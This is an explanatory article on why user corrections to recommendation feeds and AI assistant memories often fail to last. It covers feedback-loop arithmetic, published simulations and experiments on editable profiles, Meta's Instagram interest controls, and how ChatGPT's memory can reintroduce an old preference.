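Here b is the share of cooking videos she would get if the platform thought she had no interest in them, and k is how strongly the feed follows the platform's estimate of her interest. The fraction of the cooking videos shown to her that she watches is q, and a is the weight the platform gives to her latest behaviour. Let b = 0.08, k = 0.9, q = 0.9 and a = 0.1.

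She edits p to zero, and cooking drops to 8% of her feed. She watches nine tenths of it, so watched cooking videos make up 7.2% of everything she sees, and p rises to 0.0072. That raises cooking's share to about 8.6%, which gives her slightly more to watch, and so on. The process stops when an update leaves p unchanged:

p* = q · b / (1 − q · k) = 0.072 / 0.19 ≈ 0.38

At this resting point, cooking makes up 42% of the feed. The formula doesn't contain the starting value of p, so setting p to zero has no long-run effect. Each update closes 1.9% of the remaining gap, so p is halfway back after about 36 updates and 90% of the way back after about 120. With daily updates, the woman would have a noticeably better feed for several weeks, but with hourly updates, half of the effect would be gone in a day and a half.

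If cooking's share of the feed had stayed at 8%, p would have settled at 0.072. Letting the feed follow the estimate created a loop that raised p to more than five times that value, although the woman was equally willing to watch a cooking video in both cases.

Chaney and colleagues isolated the effect of such a loop in a simulation. They gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes, so a change in taste can't explain the results, and compared recommenders trained once with recommenders retrained every round on all previous data. After a single training, users with similar profiles behaved slightly more alike at first, but the effect faded. With repeated retraining, their behaviour became more alike than ideal recommendations would have made it, and the excess grew with each cycle, but the recommendations didn't become more useful to them. This happened with every method tested except random recommendation.

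Another simulation, *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), found that repeated cycles also shift the system's representation of what users prefer. In the online shop simulated in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), individual customers bought a wider range of products as the loop ran, while demand across all customers became more concentrated on a few items. So a rejected topic can return even as a person's feed becomes more varied.

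### What moves the resting point

Since editing p doesn't change where it settles, a lasting correction has to change something else in the model. There are several candidates.

| What changes after the edit | Where estimated interest settles | Cooking's share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.38 | 42% |
| The woman watches 30% of cooking videos instead of 90% | 0.03 | 11% |
| The platform caps cooking at 10% of the feed | 0.09 | 10% |
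| The platform discounts watches that its own recommendations caused | 0.07 | 14% |

Changing her behaviour lowers the estimate most, and it would work even without the edit. If she starts skipping most cooking videos, the estimate moves halfway to its new resting point in about nine updates. This matches what happened on TikTok, where skipping a topic reduced it without any button. The edit still helps because it spares her weeks of skipping through a feed full of recipes.

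The platform stores the cap separately from p, so cooking can't rise above 10% however many cooking videos she finishes. If the platform removes the cap, p starts climbing towards 0.38 again.

Kalimeris and colleagues tried a standing restriction of this kind on Facebook. They selected people whose video recommendations had averaged more than 25% borderline nudity, which broke no rules, over a week. For about 37,000 of them, they multiplied the ranking scores of such videos by 0.1 for three weeks, and they left a control group of the same size alone. Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline nudity at first, and the gap between them widened over time. A loop running in reverse would produce that pattern, since people who are shown fewer of these videos watch fewer. However, the users hadn't asked for the change, and the published results don't cover what happened after the restriction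 ended.

The method in the last row of the table discounts behaviour that the system caused. In the model, the platform could multiply each cooking watch by b/s, so that a watch counts for less when cooking fills more of the feed. The evidence then stays at q · b = 0.072 however much cooking the platform shows, which breaks the feedback loop.

Krauth and colleagues developed a more general version that weights each response by the inverse of the probability that the system would recommend the item. The response to a video that was almost certain to appear counts about once, and the response to one that had a 1 in 20 chance counts about twenty times. They prove that this removes the bias from the loop under certain assumptions, including that people's responses to a given item stay the same over time. In one simulated test, it reduced the squared prediction error by 9% compared with a model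 without the weighting. They tested its performance only in simulations, none of which included a user correction.

Discounting stops the platform from exaggerating the woman's interest in cooking, but it also fails to account for her wish to give it up. It estimates how much cooking she would watch if the platform had not been pushing it. She would still watch nine out of ten cooking videos, so the method infers that she likes cooking, and after an edit to zero the estimate is halfway back to 0.07 in about seven updates.

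*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) warns that a one-time fairness fix may fail because the feedback continues and can bring the old disparities back. An edit to a user's profile may fail for the same reason if everything that produced the old profile remains in place.

### When a large correction holds and a small one fails

The model above has one resting point because it assumes a linear relationship between the estimate and the feed. Real feeds may be nonlinear because a recommender shows only the highest-ranked videos. A moderately interesting topic might get almost no places until its videos score higher than those on other topics, and then get many.

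Suppose, as an extreme case, that cooking gets 5% of the feed whenever p is below 0.2 and 50% whenever it is above, and that the woman still watches nine tenths of what she gets. Then p settles at 0.45 if it starts above 0.2 and at 0.045 if it starts below. After an edit from 0.45 to 0.25, p climbs back to 0.45, but after an edit to 0.15, it keeps falling to 0.045 without further edits. A smooth S-shaped curve can have the same effect if it is steep enough.

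Two theoretical papers find similar tipping points in models where the user's own tastes also change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose interest in an item rises slightly with each click and falls by the same amount each time the user ignores it. When interest is zero, the user is equally likely to click or ignore the item. Above zero, a click is more likely, so each showing tends to raise interest further, and below zero each showing tends to lower it. In such a model, a correction that only makes cooking videos rarer would slow the rise in the woman's interest. To reverse it, she would have to start ignoring more than half of the cooking videos she still sees.

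Jiang and colleagues also simulated five recommenders. Four quickly narrowed the feed to the few items whose appeal grew fastest. The fifth, which recommended items at random, led to the same extremes much more slowly. Adding some random exploration to a recommender usually slows the narrowing, but it can also speed it up by helping the system find items whose appeal grows quickly. As a more reliable remedy, the researchers propose continually adding new items and limiting how often any one item appears.

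Kalimeris and colleagues criticize that model for treating items as unrelated, and instead study a recommender based on embeddings. They assume that people respond somewhat more favorably to items the system already scores highly, and less favorably to items it scores low. Under this assumption, they prove that the only equilibrium is a profile with no preferences, and that this equilibrium is unstable. In a simplified case, every score moves further from zero and keeps its sign. If a correction left cooking with a slightly positive score, that score would therefore rise again, whereas a score pushed below zero would keep falling. Neither model accounts for people getting bored with subjects they like, which probably ends many interests without any correction.

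The best field evidence on where feeds settle comes from *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), in which 68 sock-puppet accounts used TikTok through American servers for up to 16 days. Each account first searched for its assigned topics and watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos on each topic. After a day's pause, it scrolled through its feed for up to an hour a day, watching, liking and bookmarking every video that matched its interests and skipping the rest after a second or two. The accounts never rejected a topic after taking it up, so the audit doesn't directly test corrections, but it does show how much an account's starting point matters once the account behaves consistently.

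One set of 32 accounts started with cooking and then one contested subject: flat-earth theories, vaccination, climate change or US politics. Cooking took over their feeds, and this changed very little when the researchers had the accounts watch another 25 videos on the contested subject three days into scrolling. A second set of 32 started with the contested subject alone but also watched any cooking videos that turned up. The accounts assigned to climate change and vaccination still ended up with feeds of about 80% cooking. In those cases, later watching, together with the videos TikTok had or chose to show, outweighed the starting point, as in the straight-line model.

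The results for US politics were different. Accounts that started with politics alone continued to see far more politics than cooking, which stayed at about a quarter of the feed. Accounts that started with both saw mostly cooking and little politics. Yet during the scrolling phase, both groups watched both subjects whenever they appeared, which in a straight-line model should eventually lead to the same feed. The difference would make sense if the feed had two resting points and the extra 25 videos failed to move it from one to the other. But each group had only eight accounts, and two weeks may have been too short for the feeds to converge.

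Luo and colleagues propose another kind of threshold, an "inaction zone". In their theoretical model, each update to the recommendations carries a penalty, so the system responds only to signals strong enough to justify one. Their experiment is consistent with the inaction zone but doesn't test it separately. If the model is right, an occasional "Not interested" might change nothing, while a burst of them could shift the feed for weeks.

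### Why a relearned preference looks like success

A company that measures its recommender's success by engagement has little reason to notice when the recommender undoes a correction. Suppose the woman watches nine tenths of the cooking videos in her feed and half of everything else. Just after the edit, when cooking is at 8%, she watches about 53% of what the platform shows her. Once the loop has brought cooking back to 42%, she watches about 67%. In a test, a version that relearns her interest would therefore show much higher engagement than one that keeps her edit, even if nobody at the company intended that result.

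*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* describes most recommenders as built mainly for engagement. On the Chinese platform, according to Luo and colleagues, advertising, gifts to live-streamers and shopping commissions all depend on keeping people in the app, and the company's business goals determine how much each predicted action counts in the ranking. Optimizing for engagement can undermine even the platform's own efforts to reduce use. The sleep campaign was meant to get people to put their phones down, but the recommender apparently learned from their responses to the videos how to hold their attention better. Late-night use was still 3.6% above the control group's eight weeks after the campaign.

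Engagement doesn't always favour the old preference. In the Facebook experiment, Kalimeris and colleagues found that people who saw less borderline content interacted with videos up to 2% more. Those users had been getting a lot of material that can become unpleasant with repetition, so the company gained by showing less of it. It may not gain by showing fewer recipes to someone who watches every one to the end but wishes she didn't.

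## Does editing a written interest profile change recommendations, and does the edit last?

Deleting "Cooking" from a list of interests doesn't change the recommendations if the ranking model uses only an embedding. One remedy is to have the recommender rank items using the written profile that the user edits. Researchers have built several such recommenders. In most of their tests, edits changed the recommendations, though often by less than a user would expect. Very few of the tests continued past the next list of recommendations.

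### Profiles that users can read and correct

In the 1990s Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, began developing scrutable user models, which are descriptions of a user that the user can inspect and correct. Krisztian Balog, Filip Radlinski and Shushan Arakelyan applied the idea to recommendations in 2019. According to Radlinski and colleagues, the 2019 system stored a user's tastes as weighted pairs of tags and used templates to turn them into sentences like "You don't like X unless Y". Users could delete parts of a sentence but couldn't write their own.

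Three years later, Radlinski and colleagues proposed letting users write whatever they like. In one of their examples, a person enjoyed the *Lion King* musical, a monster truck show and a beer festival but disliked a football match. The generated summary mentions musicals, beer events and stunt driving, and the recommendations include Wimbledon tennis and a tour of the Heineken brewery. The person then rewrites the summary to explain that they brew their own beer and enjoy motor sports but no other sports events. The tennis disappears, and a tour of a smaller brewery replaces the Heineken tour.

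Under this proposal, the recommender can use only the summary. That would help an edit last, because no embedding would retain the old interest. But the system could still put the interest back the next time it updates the summary from the user's behaviour. Radlinski and colleagues want users to be able to review each new version.

### When the text competes with the history

A short summary leaves out much of what a long history contains, so recommending from the text alone tends to be less accurate. Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024), in *TEARS*, therefore combined the two. Their system computes one embedding from a written summary of about 170 words and another from the user's ratings, then blends them:

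user embedding = α · (text embedding) + (1 − α) · (history embedding)

When α is 1, the recommendations depend only on the text. When α is 0, editing the text has no effect.

Values in between can leave an edit too weak to matter. Take the two-number embeddings from the first section, with a cooking clip at (0.8, 0.3) and a chess clip at (0.1, 0.9). The woman's history puts her at (0.9, 0.1), but she has rewritten her summary to ask for chess instead of cooking, which puts the text at (0.1, 0.9). With α at 0.5, her blended embedding is (0.5, 0.5), and cooking still beats chess by 0.55 to 0.50. Chess moves ahead only when α is above about 0.55. (TEARS uses a neural network to turn the blend into recommendations, so its arithmetic is less tidy.)

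Penaloza and colleagues simulated the edits by having GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each summary so that the person's favourite genre became the least favourite and vice versa. The higher α was, the more the two genres moved in the top 20 recommendations. Accuracy, measured with the original summaries, peaked at an intermediate α. If a company chose α for accuracy alone, the old history would therefore still influence recommendations a good deal after an edit.

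Smaller edits also worked when α was 1. The researchers picked a film or book that ranked between 100th and 500th for a user and had the language model replace one sentence of the summary with a hint of that item's plot or themes. The item typically rose by tens of places.

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes two of the TEARS researchers, generates user summaries from songs, clothing photos and film trailers. After an edit, the system can work from the summary text alone, so the user's history doesn't dilute the change. Each simulated edit removes one concept, including indirect references to it. This matters because a summary without the word "horror" might still mention haunted houses. The researchers report that such edits steer the recommendations effectively.

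### An edit that raised every prediction

Even a recommender that uses only the text can fail to respond to what the text means. In *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) condensed each user's reviews into a profile of at most 200 tokens, about 150 words. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to predict how many stars the user would give a film or hotel based on the profile and the item's title.

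To test edits, researchers chose 200 users whose profiles didn't mention a certain feature, such as comedy. Another language model rewrote the profiles to add a liking for that feature. The researchers then ranked 200 items, half of which had the feature. Items with the feature took a larger share of the top ten after the edit, and this held for every feature they tried.

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, rebuilt the system and got similar accuracy but reached a different conclusion about edits. They took the profile of an invented person who liked romantic comedies and rewrote it to make crime and mystery thrillers the favourite genre. They then had the system predict ratings for 330 films, split equally among romance, action and crime.

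The predicted ratings rose slightly for all three genres, by amounts that did not differ significantly. The average rose from 4.096 to 4.155 stars for romance and from 3.999 to 4.085 for crime, so romance stayed ahead even though the profile now named crime as the favourite. Crime's share of the top 50 rose only from 28% to 30%.

Mamie and van den Bergh trace the problem to how Ramos and colleagues trained the model. Every training example was an item that the user had chosen and reviewed, so the data contained no mismatched pairs, such as a crime fan with a romance they would never pick. With such data, a model can predict ratings quite well by adding the user's general generosity to the item's general quality. Editing the profile then changes the estimate of generosity, which raises or lowers every item's score by about the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

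The two edit tests don't flatly contradict each other, since Ramos and colleagues edited 200 real profiles, while the reproduction used two rewrites of one invented profile and a version of the model that also had item descriptions. But Mamie and van den Bergh also tested whether the model could pick out one item a real user had liked from 99 the user had never tried. For 200 users, the model with descriptions did no better than chance, and a list of the most popular items did much better. A recommender that barely distinguishes users' tastes can't do much with a correction to them. The researchers expect that training the model to rank items, with mismatched pairs among its examples, would make edits more meaningful.

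### Asking for less

These systems handle suppressed interests less well than added ones. Ramos and colleagues also had a language model change a stated like for a feature into a dislike, and that feature's share of the top ten recommendations fell only slightly. They attribute this to the reviews, which averaged 4 stars out of 5. As a result, nearly all the profiles contained only likes, and the model had few examples of dislikes to learn from.

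Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (*SteerEval*, 2026) tested suppressions much more widely, across 94 film topics (19 genres and 75 content warnings, such as "the dog dies"). For each topic, they simulated ten users asking for more of it and the same ten asking for less, which gave 940 edits in each direction. After each edit, they ranked 100 films, half of them on the topic, and measured the probability that a film on the topic ranked above one that wasn't, which is 50% if the order is random.

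When a language model scored each film against the profile, a request for more raised that probability by 4.8 percentage points on average, and a request for less lowered it by 2.7. With a faster method, which compares an embedding of the profile with an embedding of the film's description, a request for more raised the probability by 6.4 points, but a request for less also raised it, by 4.7 points.

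Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, favourable or not, moves the profile's embedding closer to films about it. If so, someone who added "The user does not want to see Mystery movies" would get more mysteries than someone who left the profile alone. A separate list of suppressed topics would avoid this, because the system could subtract those topics instead of searching for them.

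Missing information about the films also weakened the edits. A short plot description rarely reveals whether a dog dies, and asking for fewer films in which one does had almost no effect. When the researchers added to each description whether the topic applied, the average effect of a request for less of a topic grew from 2.7 points to 16.8. Rewriting the whole profile lowered unwanted topics by 3.8 points, compared with 2.7 for adding a sentence at the end, perhaps because an added sentence can leave contradictory text in place.

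### Twenty researchers and nineteen film fans

In all the experiments described so far, software made the edits. In *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*, Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023) had 20 computer science researchers make the edits themselves, in one-hour sessions with a system that recommends papers. The system described each participant's interests as a list of concepts drawn from 20 to 25 papers. The participants had supplied some of these papers, and the research team had added related ones that the participants did not always want.

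Participants corrected the list by deleting about five concepts and adding about one, on average. Then they marked concepts to favour or exclude, checked the new recommendations and saved the papers they wanted to read. A standard score for how high the saved papers ranked in the recommendations rose by 20% when calculated over the top 20 papers, and by 47% over the top five.

The participants also used a second recommender that had no written profile, which they could correct only by excluding papers from their history. This system improved by 19% and 40% on the same two measures, and the two systems' gains did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Removing the evidence for an interest may therefore work about as well as editing a description of it, at least when the history has only 25 items. For a history of thousands of watched videos, correcting a list of concepts would be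 far quicker than excluding individual videos.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, let people type requests instead of editing a profile. The simplified ranking formula in the first section had no term for what the user asked for, and CTRL-Rec in effect adds one:

Value = usual score + w · (predicted satisfaction with the item, given the request)

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes looking for films with typed requests and eight minutes without them. They had filters for genre and decade both times. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.4 with requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They liked about the same share of the recommended films both times.

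The researchers set w at 0.995, which gave the request nearly all the weight. A platform that also optimized for engagement would probably choose a lower value. The formula could hold a standing request such as "Never recommend me war movies", but if w were low, strong enough evidence that the user watches war films could outweigh it. The study was too short to test this.

All of these experiments compare recommendations before an edit with those right after it, or at most over an hour's session. None of them has users keep watching for weeks or lets the system rebuild the profile from new behaviour. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how long an edit persists. These experiments mainly address the first of the four tests of a lasting correction, whether the correction takes effect.

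### The interest list behind Instagram's controls

Meta's published results from the system behind Instagram's Your Algorithm go further. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company infers interests, stores users' edits and applies them to the feed. The researchers all work at Meta, which says parts of the system have been running for more than a year.

A language model first proposes interests based on a user's recent activity. The system then keeps each proposed interest only if it finds at least three supporting events, such as watched videos, in the user's history. The app displays a ranked selection of the remaining interests. The rest can still influence recommendations, so a user can't check everything the system has inferred.

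The system stores the supporting events with each inferred interest, so Meta's records could supply the provenance that Instagram's "From Running" label leaves out.

What happens to an entry over time depends on where it came from:

| Entry | How it enters the profile | How long it lasts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred interest | The model proposes it and the user's activity supports it | It may expire when the supporting evidence fades | Helps find and rank videos |
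| Added interest | The user types it in, with or without any related history | Until the user changes it | Gets its own supply of videos and help in the ranking |
| Promoted interest | The user asks for more of an existing interest | It outranks later inferences | Gives matching videos higher priority |
| Removed or suppressed interest | The user deletes an interest or asks for less of it | Later inferences can't overwrite it | Leaves the active profile or triggers measures against matching videos |

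The last three rows are overrides. When Meta's software updates the profile, it merges new inferences with the old ones but keeps the user's edits out of the merge. A rebuild therefore can't silently restore a deleted interest to the profile. (AI assistants can store overrides separately too, as a later section explains.)

Meta also asked 393 users to review 7,261 of the interests it showed them, and they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the entries they rejected, 41% were things the user had watched but wasn't interested in, 29% were passing interests, and 21% were of no interest to the user.

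In the first two groups, which make up 70% of the rejections, the system was probably right about what the person had watched but wrong about what they wanted to see in future. Requiring more evidence would do little to prevent these errors, because the evidence is real. It would also leave more genuine interests off the list. In a comparison with reference profiles written by a language model, raising the requirement from no supporting events to three increased the share of inferred interests that were correct from 69.9% to 77.4%, but reduced the share of reference interests that the inferred profiles included from 46.2% to 28.7%.

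A better model for proposing interests helps more. Another test compared models' proposed interests with lists users had made by confirming correct proposals and adding missing interests. About 81% of the first ten interests from Meta's current model matched these lists, compared with 57% for the previous model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google, scored about 80% on the first ten but did better than Meta's current model over the whole profile.

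### How "Painting" gets into the feed

Guo and colleagues illustrate the system with a user who adds Painting and suppresses Reality TV. When she types "Painting", the software converts her text to a standard form and checks it against Meta's content rules. If the text passes, the profile changes immediately, even if she has never watched a painting video.

The system then searches for painting videos, because boosting painting in the ranking would have no effect if there were none among the candidates. It searches for the word "Painting", for related phrases that suit her other interests, and for videos whose embeddings are close to that of "Painting". If she has watched painting videos before, it also looks for videos that appeal to people with similar histories. It discards off-topic results and adds the rest to the ordinary candidates.

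These painting videos would normally rank below videos on subjects she already watches, because there is little evidence that she will watch them. The system therefore temporarily boosts their ranking and can reserve a few of the top places for them. It also tracks how much painting she has seen recently, so that it can promote the subject less after she has seen a lot. If the amount has fallen, it may search for more painting videos.

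On the day a user added new interests, Instagram showed at least one matching video for 79.6% of them, averaged across users who then viewed more than ten videos. To measure the system's contribution, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with parts of the system switched off. Without the ranking boosts, the share of new interests with a same-day match was 8.7 percentage points lower. Switching off the reserved places as well lowered it by another 11.1 points, and switching off the dedicated searches too lowered it by another 13.7, for a total of 33.5. The drop attributed to each part might have been different if the researchers had switched them off in a different order.

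With all of these parts off, roughly 46% of new interests still got a match, because the ordinary recommender sometimes shows such videos anyway. This estimate assumes that the full system's rate in this experiment was close to 79.6%, though the experiment defined a match slightly more narrowly. On that estimate, the edit made the difference for about a third of new interests. A match is also easy to get, since one painting video in a long day of scrolling is enough.

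Other results suggest that many users get more than one video on the subjects they declare. Among users who had declared an interest and met the study's criteria, 82.6% got at least 5% of their recommendations on declared subjects. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, because people often add subjects they already watch. A separate AI model, which analysed the videos themselves instead of their captions, classified 87.2% of a sample as on topic.

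### Why an added interest can still fade

Painting stays in the profile until the user changes it, but its initial boost is temporary. If she watches and likes the first painting videos, the ordinary recommender learns from that and starts suggesting more on its own. If she skips them, the system is less likely to keep showing her painting videos after the boost ends, even though painting is still on her list. This fits the time limit Hutchinson reported for new interests on Facebook.

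In an earlier version of the system, an added interest could also fade because the system stopped running dedicated searches for any interest that reached a fixed age. Guo and colleagues replaced that cutoff with a rotation that favours interests whose videos the user hasn't seen for a while. In a seven-day randomized comparison, the share of active interests for which the user watched a matching video for at least three seconds was 8.3% higher than under the old policy. Older interests still need a minimum number of recent views to qualify, so an addition can stay in the profile but stop getting dedicated searches.

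Promoting an interest too strongly causes the opposite problem, such as a feed flooded with painting. The system originally counted once a day how much of each interest a user had seen. With real-time counts and adjusted limits, a measure of days with flooded feeds fell by 15.4% in a six-day experiment.

Users had a mixed reaction to the videos they had asked for. Those with at least one declared interest liked 11.55% of recommendations on declared subjects and 9.90% of the others. In the feedback controls, they gave 6.44 positive taps for every negative one on declared subjects, compared with 2.95 on other recommendations. Yet they spent 10% less time on each requested video and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip it within three seconds.

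These comparisons between groups of videos can't show that the declaration caused the differences. The feed draws on years of data about which videos hold these people's attention, while a newly declared interest, such as painting, starts with little evidence about which videos they prefer. People may also declare interests they aspire to, such as pottery, and approve of the videos more than they enjoy watching them. Recommendations on declared subjects had 1.9 times the like rate of videos that people watched through Instagram's search, and 26% more viewing time.

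Either way, the lower viewing time could make an addition less likely to last. A recommender that weighed viewing time as heavily as the ranking formula in the first section would tend to rank the requested videos lower again once it stopped boosting them. Someone who looked only at likes and feedback taps would conclude that the feed needed more of these videos.

### What happens to "Reality TV"

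When the user suppresses Reality TV, the system records her decision where later inferences can't overwrite it. If she watches ten more reality clips, the language model may infer the interest again, but her decision takes precedence. Reality TV therefore stays suppressed in the interest list, including after the next rebuild.

CLEAR doesn't replace Instagram's ordinary feed recommender, which still learns from whatever she watches. Her old reality TV viewing can still affect its predictions, and nothing in the published design removes that effect. To apply the suppression, Instagram has to filter out unwanted videos after the recommender has selected them as candidates.

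It does this with a filter that removes candidate videos based on the group, or cluster, they belong to. The filter can miss related videos in other clusters, such as a dating show clip in a celebrity gossip cluster. Guo and colleagues therefore also tested lowering the ranking of ordinary recommendations similar to the suppressed interest. This addresses the fourth test of a lasting correction, which is whether it covers the same preference under other names.

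They randomly assigned users to the filter alone or the filter plus this demotion, and measured the share of suppressed interests that still appeared in recommended videos. With the demotion, that share was 11.8% lower on the same day, 21.8% lower at 7 days, 15.3% lower at 14 days and 24.0% lower at 28 days. All four differences were statistically significant.

The demotion was still helping after four weeks, longer than any of the profile-editing experiments above lasted. But these are relative reductions, and Meta published no absolute rate of reappearance for either group. If 50% of suppressed interests reappeared at 28 days with the filter alone, the demotion would lower that to 38%; if the rate were 5%, it would fall to 3.8%. Users would have good reason to call the control broken at 38% but would probably be satisfied at 3.8%.

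The percentages don't show whether suppressions wear off, either. If 10% of suppressed interests reappeared on the first day and 40% at 28 days with the filter alone, the demotion would have reduced those figures to 8.8% and 30.4%. Suppressed interests would be returning in large numbers in both groups, but the published reductions would be the same. Those reductions would also fit a reappearance rate that stayed flat or fell.

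The experiment also doesn't show how much the filter achieves compared with no suppression, because both groups had the filter. The published results don't separate users who avoided the suppressed subject from those who kept watching it, although continued watching is what undid the correction on TikTok. The measure appears to count whether an interest reappeared, but not how often. If so, one dating-show clip in a month would count the same as a feed full of them, even though only the full feed would be a reversion.

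Meta evaluated its own product with data outsiders don't have. Randomization makes the differences between groups credible, but Meta chose which figures to publish. Kaplan and colleagues published cooking's actual share of the TikTok feed with and without the correction, so their audit of a few scripted accounts is more informative on this point than Meta's experiment.

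## Where do corrections get lost in an AI assistant's memory?

Instagram stores users' changes to their interest list where later inferences can't overwrite them. AI assistants also keep written descriptions of their users, and several now let users edit those descriptions. But an assistant can usually consult old chats, files and connected apps too, and these may still contain the information the user just corrected. The assistant may then use the old information in a reply, or copy it back when it next rewrites the description.

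### From saved notes to a rewritten summary

ChatGPT's memory has gone through three versions since 2024. The first had only saved memories, and OpenAI compares using it to talking to someone who took a few notes but forgot everything else. This version was easy to correct. If the only record of a man's diet was the note "is vegetarian", he could delete it, and new chats would start without it.

In April 2025 OpenAI added the first version of dreaming, the background process that builds memories from past chats. It supplemented saved memories for about a year because it wasn't good enough to work alone. Deleting the saved memory about the man's diet might no longer be enough to make ChatGPT forget it, since ChatGPT could also infer the diet from the recipes he had asked for.

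The June 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory relies on dreaming and shows users a memory summary. They can type a correction into a text field or highlight a passage to correct it. They can also tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. Free accounts were about to get dreaming for the first time, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

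OpenAI compared how well the three versions recalled facts, followed preferences and stayed current. To answer the recall prompts well, ChatGPT needed a fact from an earlier chat, such as which camera the user owns. For preferences, OpenAI checked, for example, whether a vegetarian who asked for meal-prep ideas got vegetarian dishes. For staying current, it used prompts whose right answer depends on how much time has passed. In OpenAI's example, a user who has come home from Singapore asks which takeout places are still open, and ChatGPT, relying on an outdated memory, suggests restaurants in Singapore.

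The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports OpenAI's results. Recall rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4%, apparently in 2024, to 71.3% in 2026, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* reports that the 2024 version was 9.4% accurate on time-sensitive questions.

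These are large gains, though the newest version still failed more than a quarter of the preference tests. We can also learn little from them about corrections, because none of the tests OpenAI describes involves a user telling ChatGPT that a memory is wrong. The tests of whether memories stay current come closest, but a trip in July ends on a known date, so the system can infer from the date that the memory is stale, whereas the only sign that someone has given up a diet may be one sentence in one chat.

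### Following one correction through ChatGPT

Suppose the man from the first section, who has gone back to eating meat, tries to correct ChatGPT. His correction can get lost at several points, some documented by OpenAI and others inferred from the design.

He might make the correction in a chat that doesn't carry it over to his other chats. OpenAI documents three such cases. A temporary chat can use existing memories but doesn't create or update any. If ChatGPT suggests tofu there and he replies that he eats meat now, it may follow the correction for the rest of that chat, but his memory stays the same. New messages in a chat he has locked don't personalize his regular chats. If he uses a project with project-only memory, chats outside the project can't refer to what he says there.

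So he opens the memory summary instead, highlights the sentence that calls him a vegetarian and types that he eats meat again. OpenAI warns that memory updates can take time to spread through the system but doesn't say how long. A chat he starts a minute later might still use the old version.

He can also edit only what the summary shows, and it leaves some details out. If one of those details is that he avoids gelatine, correcting the sentence about vegetarianism might not affect it. OpenAI documents that the summary omits details, but not how an edit affects them.

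Meanwhile, his chat history still contains forty requests for tofu recipes and the two-year-old message in which he said he was vegetarian. The next time the background process updates the summary, it can read those chats again. OpenAI documents this use of past chats and says the updates are continual.

It is an inference that an ordinary update would put "vegetarian" back, as a recommender does when it rebuilds a profile from an uncorrected log. OpenAI's help pages don't specify whether the man's edit remains a separate instruction that later updates must respect, or becomes ordinary text that they can rewrite. A good update would keep the edit either way, since it is newer than the recipes and directly contradicts them. But the update has to treat that one sentence as overriding forty chats. If it looks mainly for whatever comes up most often, it will put "vegetarian" back.

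The old preference can also return through files and connected apps. ChatGPT may be able to read a meal plan he uploaded last year, or an email in which an airline confirms his vegetarian meal. OpenAI documents this access but doesn't explain how ChatGPT weighs an email against an edit, so outsiders can't be sure the email would ever override his correction. Always trusting the newest source wouldn't always help. If the airline copies his meal choice from an old customer profile, its next confirmation will be more recent than his correction and still wrong.

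Then he asks for a week of dinners. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT searches his history only when relevant context is likely to improve the answer. If it doesn't search, a correction that exists only in an old chat has no effect. If it does, the search may still miss the correction. Suppose his history contains 41 passages about his diet, 40 recipes and the correction, and the search returns ten. If all 41 matched his request equally well, the correction would have a 24% chance of being returned. The recipes probably match better, which would make the chance lower. OpenAI doesn't publish how its search ranks passages, so this step is an inference too.

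The old fact can also enter a reply through a web search. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use dietary preferences to refine a restaurant search. If it added "vegetarian" to the query, the man would get a list of vegetarian restaurants and might assume they were the best places nearby.

Finally, the model may receive both the old preference and the correction, and follow the wrong one. Its input could contain "is vegetarian" from a saved memory, "eats meat again" from the summary and three tofu recipes from old chats. The model then has to infer from the wording, and any dates, that the second statement replaced the first. It may also combine the two and suggest six meatless dinners and one roast chicken. OpenAI's help pages don't mention the software marking one statement as a correction or ranking it above the others, so this problem is again inferred from the design.

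### Clearing a fact from every source

To remove a remembered fact, OpenAI tells users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, then remove the fact from the summary, other saved memories, regular and archived chats, Library files and connected apps. The man would have to find and delete forty chats, including some with recipes he may still cook. Disconnecting Gmail would stop ChatGPT from looking there again, but it wouldn't delete past chats that had already used his email.

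Google similarly says that to delete something Gemini learned from a connected app, a user must delete every chat that contains the information and also disconnect the app. If the user does only one of these, Gemini might find the information again in a past chat or in the app. A user who wants to keep Gmail connected could delete the email itself, but Google warns that Gemini may take days to reflect the change.

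Complete deletion would probably work for the man, since ChatGPT would presumably suggest ordinary meals if it had no information about his diet. Deletion wouldn't help a vegetarian who had become vegan, because she needs the assistant to remember the new fact as well as forget the old one. The message "I used to be vegetarian, but I'm vegan now" contains the old fact, so if she deleted every chat that mentioned vegetarianism, she would also delete her correction.

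OpenAI recommends saved memories for facts that ChatGPT should always keep in mind. A saved memory stays until the user deletes it, whereas details from past chats can change as the system updates them. Users can also write custom instructions in the settings to tell ChatGPT what to know about them and how to respond. Both are separate from the summary, as an override would be, but OpenAI doesn't promise in its help pages that they take priority over later inferences.

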